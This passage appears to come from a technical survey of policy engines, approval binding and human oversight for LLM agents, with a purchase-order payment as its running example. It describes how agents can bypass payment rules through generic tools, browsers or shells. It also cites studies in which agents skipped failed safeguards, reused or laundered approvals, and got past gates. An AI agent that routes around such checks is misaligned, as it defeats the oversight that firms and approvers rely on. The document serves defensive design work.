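*AgentSpec* (2025) has the simplest structure. Each rule specifies a triggering event (such as an attempted action), a condition to check and a response. The response can stop the agent, call another action, prompt the user to inspect the request or prompt the model to examine itself. Developers could write a custom condition that looks up who authorised PO-17, but the language has no built-in way to express this check.

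Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules about tool names and arguments. One rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only if the recipient is Alice, and the engine blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's instruction and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver then compares the old and new policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

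$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The agent's rights can shrink without approval, but any change that would allow a new call needs approval from a person or through a setting.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful injection attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent while the agent completed about as many tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still relies on a language model to filter hostile instructions when it updates the policy. The solver answers this objection if a careful person reviews the expansions. But the main tests approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so their low attack rates still depended on the model. (The first policy alone, written before the model had read anything hostile, had already cut successful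 attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent.)

Progent assumes the user is honest, which is reasonable for prompt injection but wrong for separation of duty. If Ana tells her agent to order and pay for PO-17, the policy written from her instruction will allow both. A later update could forbid the agent to pay for PO-17 once it has ordered the goods. The update would take effect automatically because it removes a right, but it would apply only to that agent's run, and Ana's other agents have their own policies.

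*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps a trace of the agent's calls with their inputs, outputs and relevant facts about the tools' data. A developer can require that one call happen before another, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. A solver checks each proposed call, and if the call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another.

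Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen after a call, such as closing a file after opening it. These aren't safety properties, and Agent-C can't force the model to make the missing call. It permits a call as long as some continuation could satisfy the rules, but it doesn't check whether anyone eligible is left to make the remaining calls. If the agent stops too early, the run ends in an error state.

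An entry in Agent-C's trace doesn't record who made the call. A developer could supply a function that looks up whether the payer differs from whoever placed the order, but then that function, rather than Agent-C, checks separation of duty. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data, which no longer holds once two agents work on PO-18 at the same time.

Silverlock's design is the most detailed from a commercial vendor. Its engine tracks which protected resources a task has touched and removes capabilities accordingly until someone authorises a new task. Ana could therefore order PO-17 in one task and pay for it in the next, just as she could with two sessions. The log records the necessary information about who started each task, but auditors and later policy reviews use it, and the engine's decisions do not. ToolGuardian's rules about earlier calls likewise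 cover sequences of actions rather than the people behind them.

| Engine | What it remembers | Can it require a different party? |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, Open Policy Agent | Nothing about earlier decisions | Yes, if each request includes the parties and the history |
| AgentSpec | Whatever a developer's conditions look up | Only through a condition the developer writes |
| Progent | The current policy | No, its rules have no field for the caller |
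| Agent-C | The calls in one agent's run | Only through a function the developer writes |
| Silverlock's design | Protected resources that the task has touched | Not across separate tasks |

The older general-purpose engines are therefore a better starting point for separation of duty than those built for agents, as long as the firm maintains the history.

### Compliance, completed tasks and delay

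Kamath and colleagues compared several guardrails on simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. One of them, DynaGuard, uses a second language model as a judge. These are the results with the open model Qwen3-32B, where a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy:

| Guardrail | Retail: followed policy | Retail: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed | Average time per task |
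|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

Agent-C's perfect compliance is expected, because the engine refuses any call that breaks the rules used to measure compliance. Task completion is better evidence of how well it works. Agents completed about twice as many retail tasks with Agent-C as with no guardrail, probably because the model could correct itself after a refused call. On airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, by the equivalent of one or two tasks out of 50. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so its lower compliance may partly reflect how they translated the policy.

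Stronger models gain less from a policy engine on ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93 per cent of tasks without a guardrail, and Agent-C raised its completed tasks from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent. But when simulated customers tried to get something forbidden, the model took the harmful action in 29 per cent of cases without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. Newer models may well do better, but the result with these customers is a reason to keep the engine even if they do.

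Agent-C increased the average time for ordinary tasks by 44 per cent with Qwen3-32B. This delay probably matters little for a purchase order that waits days for delivery, but it might matter to a customer on the telephone. None of these tests included a rule requiring two parties to act, so they don't measure how well an engine separates duties between agents.

### Who may change the rules

Progent has a language model write each policy, and Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could translate written policies into Agent-C's language well enough to match the hand-written version on retail tasks. Using a model this way saves work, but it could let an agent write its own limits. Lee and Lee hold that an agent may be a subject of policy but never its "author", meaning whoever puts the policy into force. An agent may therefore draft a policy for a person to approve.

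Reviewing the text of a policy isn't enough, because its effect also depends on the data it refers to. Lee and Lee tested 90 changes to a data-sharing agreement. Six of them only reclassified a field, for example by changing its sensitivity, and left the policy text alone. All six changed what the system allowed, but a program that checked the policy text for risky differences passed them. The Rego rule has the same weakness. If Ana's agent can edit the list of who is accountable for each agent, it can assign her payment agent to Ben, and the unchanged rule will then permit the payment.

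### Routes that bypass the rule

An engine can apply the rule for payments only if it recognises a payment. Schneider made this point about his policy on messages. A program may have many ways to send one, some of them obscure, and the policy works only if its definition of "send" includes them all. An agent may have at least four ways to pay for PO-17:

| Route | What the engine receives |
|---|---|
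| The `authorise_payment` tool | An order number and an amount |
| A general `update_record` tool | A table, a row and the new status "paid" |
| A web browser | A click at a position on the screen |
| A shell | A command, perhaps to run a script the agent has just written |

Only the first matches the rule by name. Blocking unlisted tools by default doesn't help if the firm has listed the browser and the shell because the agent needs them for other work. Even among ordinary tools, one business action may have several names, such as `pay_invoice`, `release_payment` and `run_payment_batch`. The firm can map these to one step, "authorise the payment", before the engine decides, but it has to update the mapping whenever a tool changes.

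No complete mapping is possible for a shell or a browser. Guessing what a script will do from its text works for simple cases but fails for others. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that current enforcement work deals with separate tools with well-defined meanings. It also explains that least privilege is hard to set for agents because a language model can act as many different programs, and no developer has written down which rights each one needs.

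Lee and Lee found that a constraint on the tool call protected only the fields it named. Instructions in the prompt to respect the limits on certain protected fields failed to keep those fields from reaching the model in all 105 cases. The constraint kept them out in all 105. But in seven cases the sensitive values were outside the named fields, and the constraint didn't stop any of them.

Agents may look for ways around a failed or blocked step without any hostile intent. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, made protective services such as backups and file scans fail while agents were working. In 41 of 249 runs with these faults, the agent performed the sensitive operation without the protection, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. In 39 of those 50 cases it still completed the task, so the user might not have noticed a problem. A refusal from a policy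 engine could have a similar effect. Progent's default refusal message includes the instruction to "try other tools or arguments", which is safe only if the engine controls every tool the agent might try next.

### Checking at the resource as well

The standard reply is to enforce the rule where the effect happens, as well as at the tool call. The purchasing system would run the PO-17 check whenever anything tries to mark an order as paid, whether the request came from a tool, a browser or a script. The bank would accept payment instructions only from the purchasing system. Every route the agent could take would then go through the same check.

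Ma and colleagues tested this idea with a system called ARGUS, which keeps the protective requirements separate from the agent's plan and checks them again just before each sensitive effect. They found 97 violations in 288 runs without enforcement and none in 576 runs with it. Helping the agent find a safe alternative, instead of only blocking it, also let some models complete more tasks. The results are encouraging, but they cover only the sensitive operations the researchers had placed behind the check, so they can't show how many such operations a real firm would overlook.

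The resource needs the same information as the policy engine. If a shell command reaches the purchasing system through a shared service account, the system receives neither Ana's name nor the delegation chain. It should refuse such requests, but older business software often has no way to require a delegation chain. A firm with such software could put a small service in front of it that requires the chain, and block all other connections to the software.

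Schneider showed that several monitors acting together enforce all of their policies, so adding a check at the resource can't weaken the one in the harness. The second check can cause extra refusals, for instance if the two differ on who is accountable for an agent. Both checks should also use the same history, because two separate copies would bring back the race over PO-18.

Agents can act on systems the firm doesn't control. If Ana's agent can order chairs on a supplier's website with a company card, the purchasing system never receives a request. The network controls in Silverlock's design help only partly, because encryption usually hides whether the agent is placing an order or checking a price on the same site. The firm has to block the agent's access to either the site or the card.

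## Tying an approval to the exact action that runs

The rules so far set who may approve a step on PO-17, but they don't guarantee that the payment Ben approves is the payment the bank receives. Suppose Ana's agent asks Ben to approve \$900 for the chair supplier. A harness can freeze a request before the policy engine checks it, but Ben's approval needs the same protection, or the agent could raise the amount after he agrees. If the approval stays valid after the first payment, the agent can pay the \$900 twice. Both failures can happen even though the proposer and the approver are different people. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work by Wang on this problem in agents, called "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the action that runs.

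Programmers call this kind of fault a gap between time of check and time of use. When a policy engine approves an action, the gap lasts milliseconds, but a person may approve a payment hours before it runs. One countermeasure in *Mind the Gap* (2025) rewrites the user's request so that the agent rechecks the current state just before acting. This still relies on the model following an instruction, so a check outside the model is safer.

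### The remedy step by step

For the payment on PO-17, the process could look like this:

1. Ana's agent submits a typed request, with separate fields for the operation, the order number, the recipient's account number, the amount and the currency.
2. A trusted program computes a digest of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the content changes.
3. Ben approves that digest. His approval has an identifier, an expiry time and one permitted use.
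4. The executor, the program that holds the payment credentials, computes the digest of what it is about to run and compares it with the one Ben approved. It also checks that the approval is unused and current, and that the history of PO-17 still permits the payment.
5. The executor marks the approval as used, makes the payment, and records the request, the approval and the outcome.

The digest of a request $x$ is

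$$id(x) = H(canon(x))$$

where $canon$ puts the fields into one standard format, so that "900" and "900.00" don't produce different digests for the same payment. $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody should be able to find two different requests with the same result.

A digest protects only what is in the request. If the request names the supplier and the payment program looks up the bank account later, somebody can change the account after Ben approves and the digest will still match. So the request must include the account number. If the request is to run a script, the digest must cover the script's contents as well as its name.

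Single-use tokens can still allow duplicate payments. Suppose the payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. Ana's agent asks for a new token, and the issuer, which still has Ben's approval on file, provides one. The firm then pays twice, even though each token was used only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "semantic replay" and proposes that the issuer keep a permanent record of the authorised action, the confirmation and the number of executions left. In the paper's tests, both the proposed system and an ordinary server ledger with the same information prevented duplicates, so the stored record mattered more than the token's design.

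To prevent a second payment, the bank must also recognise a repeated instruction as the same payment, which it can do if the firm includes a unique payment number. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system that marks the permission as used in a ledger before the action runs. If the executor then crashes, Ben may have to approve again, but that is better than paying twice.

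### Four roles and 313 test cases

Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, built and measured a system of this kind in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. It has four roles:

- a planner drafts each action;
- a policy gate answers "allow", "ask" or "deny";
- an executor checks the approval again and runs the action;
- an auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The gate is a conventional program with a file of 17 rules. The agent can't write to the gate, the rules or the log. "Ask" means a person must approve, and the system treats silence as a refusal.

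Jing tested eight variants, from direct execution without checks to the deployed system, on 313 cases. There were 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to get a dangerous action past the gate, 31 attempts to alter an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. Five of the 122 bypass attempts could never have run, which leaves 117 for the main measure of attack success. These are the results for five of the variants:

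| Variant | Successful attacks | Benign tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture, with file check by the executor | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The file check is the best test of step 4. It increased the share of altered actions blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent, but made no difference to the 117 bypass attempts. An early version had compared a digest of the request rather than the file that would run. Another defect let an agent reuse an approval. With that defect, the system blocked 77.8 per cent of reuse attempts. It blocked all of them after each approval was limited to a single use.

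Much of the protection came from the sandbox, which restricts the files and services a program can reach, regardless of who approved the action. The sandbox reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.8 to 7.7 per cent, so a firm that copied only the four roles should not expect the lower rate.

The 7.7 per cent also comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 it could evaluate (7.6 per cent) succeeded. The close match is partly a coincidence, because none of those five were among the five the model predicted would succeed. A direct comparison is more convincing, because 45 of 88 attacks went from refused to executed when the sandbox was switched off, and none changed from executed to refused.

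The sandbox also caused all the wrongly refused tasks. The first count was 20.4 per cent, but Jing found that the model had mistaken five harmless reads for writes, which left 6 refusals out of 54. He attributes these to the sandbox allowing writes in a smaller area than the gate does. Aligning the two areas might remove some of them.

The log lost records when programs wrote to it at the same time, a fault that tests with one writer didn't reveal. The loss was 9.66 per cent with two programs and 31.32 per cent with eight. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. A rule based on history would be unreliable with a log that loses records.

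Jing also told three language models to require approval before any dangerous action, and had them judge 150 of the cases five times each. They let through between 89.8 and 100 per cent of the bypass attempts. The test was harsher on the models than these figures suggest, because Jing counted "ask" as permission, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. A model that followed its instruction and asked for approval therefore still failed. He scored the gate the same way, but on the full set of cases, so the exact difference between its results and the models' means little. The models were also inconsistent, with all five runs agreeing on only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

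The study is a preprint by one author, who tested his own system on a single Windows machine. He finalized the benchmark before testing but repaired the system after it failed some cases, so new attacks might succeed more often than those in the benchmark. He did not test agents that collude. The results support binding approvals to content but provide no evidence that the approver is independent.

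### Keeping writers from running what they write

*L3M*, the Amazon system that can give building and running a program to different agents, also has a gate that approves the program's exact bytes before anyone runs it. Separating building from running follows a rule for computer memory, under which a program may write to an area or execute it, but not both. It also resembles Clark and Wilson's rule that whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it.

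For example, an agent may edit a build file, which contains the commands for assembling a program, but only a person can approve it. The approval is a hash of the file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, so editing any of these cancels the approval. The agent can't supply arguments when the file runs, so it can't use them to change what the file does.

This approval can be used any number of times. That is sensible for a build file, which a team may need to run 50 times a day, but not for a payment.

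L3M always requires a human to approve build files, but separating the agent that builds a program from the agent that runs it is optional. To separate them, a firm has to give the two agents different rights. The build also needs its own sandbox, because compiling a program can execute code.

For actions that the system can neither undo nor limit in advance, a second model reviews the agent's reasons, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree. In tests on 37 programming tasks, a person would have had to decide 2.4 per cent of the reviewed calls. Review increased the number of model calls by roughly 85 per cent without clearly changing how many tasks the agent completed. The tests did not measure how many harmful calls the reviewer caught. Agreement between the two models is only a check for error and does not provide the second party that a payment needs.

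### A permission for one action

In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at a security company, present EBL-Core, a specification for moving from a proposed action to permission to run it. EBL-Core uses one object to record the system's decision and the evidence it was based on, and a separate object, the execution grant, to permit exactly one action. A grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", all of which are final.

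In the paper's example, a treasury request allows a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to an approved recipient, Alice. The agent proposes sending 7,500. The policies require an approved recipient, a sufficient balance and enough human approvals. If all the evidence is valid, the system issues a grant to send 7,500 to Alice. The agent can't use that grant to send 7,600, even though the original request would have allowed that amount, or to send the money to Bob instead.

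When the executor uses the grant, it must check that the policy versions, the evidence and the relevant circumstances are all the same as when the system made its decision. This could be too strict for a busy account, because those circumstances include the balance, and any other payment would change it and force the system to decide again. A firm could avoid asking Ben a second time by treating his approval as evidence for that exact payment, with the approval staying valid until its own expiry time.

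Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation of the specification. All 34 decision tests and all 15 tests of the grant's life cycle gave the expected results. In each of 100 trials with 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, exactly one attempt succeeded. The tests show that the specification can work as a program, but they used a store in one computer's memory and no real payment service. The specification requires the final check, the use of the grant and the effect to happen as one indivisible step, which is hard to arrange when the effect happens at an outside bank.

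| | Jing's system | L3M's build files | Execution grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | The exact content that will run | The file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls | Every field of one action, with the policies and evidence |
| Number of uses | One | Unlimited until an edit | One |
| Who approves | Fixed rules, and a person for "ask" | A person | Fixed rules, which can require human approvals |

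EBL-Core doesn't itself require the proposer and the approver to be different people. The firm has to put that rule in its policy, along with the list of conflicting steps and the party accountable for each agent.

### What a person has to see

A digest shows which request Ben approved, but not whether he read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 (some reports belong to both groups), the approval prompt gave too little information, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

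*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval more directly. It analysed data from 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action separately still approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request (40.3 per cent).

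Another group in the study wrote standing rules first and received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They blocked even less, by 20.1 percentage points. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. An unrequested action can look reasonable on its own, especially if the original request isn't displayed next to it.

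Habit probably matters more over a long working day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often, so some may be moving their attention elsewhere rather than giving up. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learns from Ben's clicks could permanently allow actions he approved only because he was tired.

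*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person about every action can be less safe than asking rarely. Some invented numbers show when this is true. Suppose one of 400 payments is fraudulent. If Ben has to review all of them, he notices the fraud with probability 0.4. If a program sends him only the 20 riskiest, he notices it with probability 0.9, provided it is among them. If the program selects the fraudulent payment with probability 0.8, the chance of catching it is

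$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

which is better than 0.4. Asking less often is safer as long as the program selects the fraudulent payment with probability above $0.4 / 0.9 \approx 0.44$. An attacker who knows how the program chooses can try to stay below its threshold, so some payments, such as the first to a new bank account, should always go to a person.

The approval screen also has to contain enough for Ben to disagree. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. On PO-17, "pay \$900" looks fine unless Ben can also see that the goods never arrived. A useful screen would include:

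- the exact amount and bank account, taken from the request that the digest covers;
- the original order and who authorised it;
- evidence of delivery from a source that Ana and her agents can't alter;
- the combined result of this payment and the earlier steps, such as two orders that together exceed a limit;
- anything that has changed since an earlier approval.

A conventional program should build Ben's approval screen from the stored records. If Ana's agent writes the summary, Ben is judging her account of the purchase, so his approval adds little. He also needs the time and the authority to refuse.

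*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects ways to keep reviewers attentive, including adding deliberate friction, rotating people between tasks, monitoring for low-quality approvals, and choosing reviewers with enough expertise to judge the output. A firm could make Ben type the amount from the delivery record before the approve button works, though he would soon learn to do that without thinking too. The firm can test how carefully he checks by adding a few faulty orders to his queue, with the payments disabled, and counting how many he approves.
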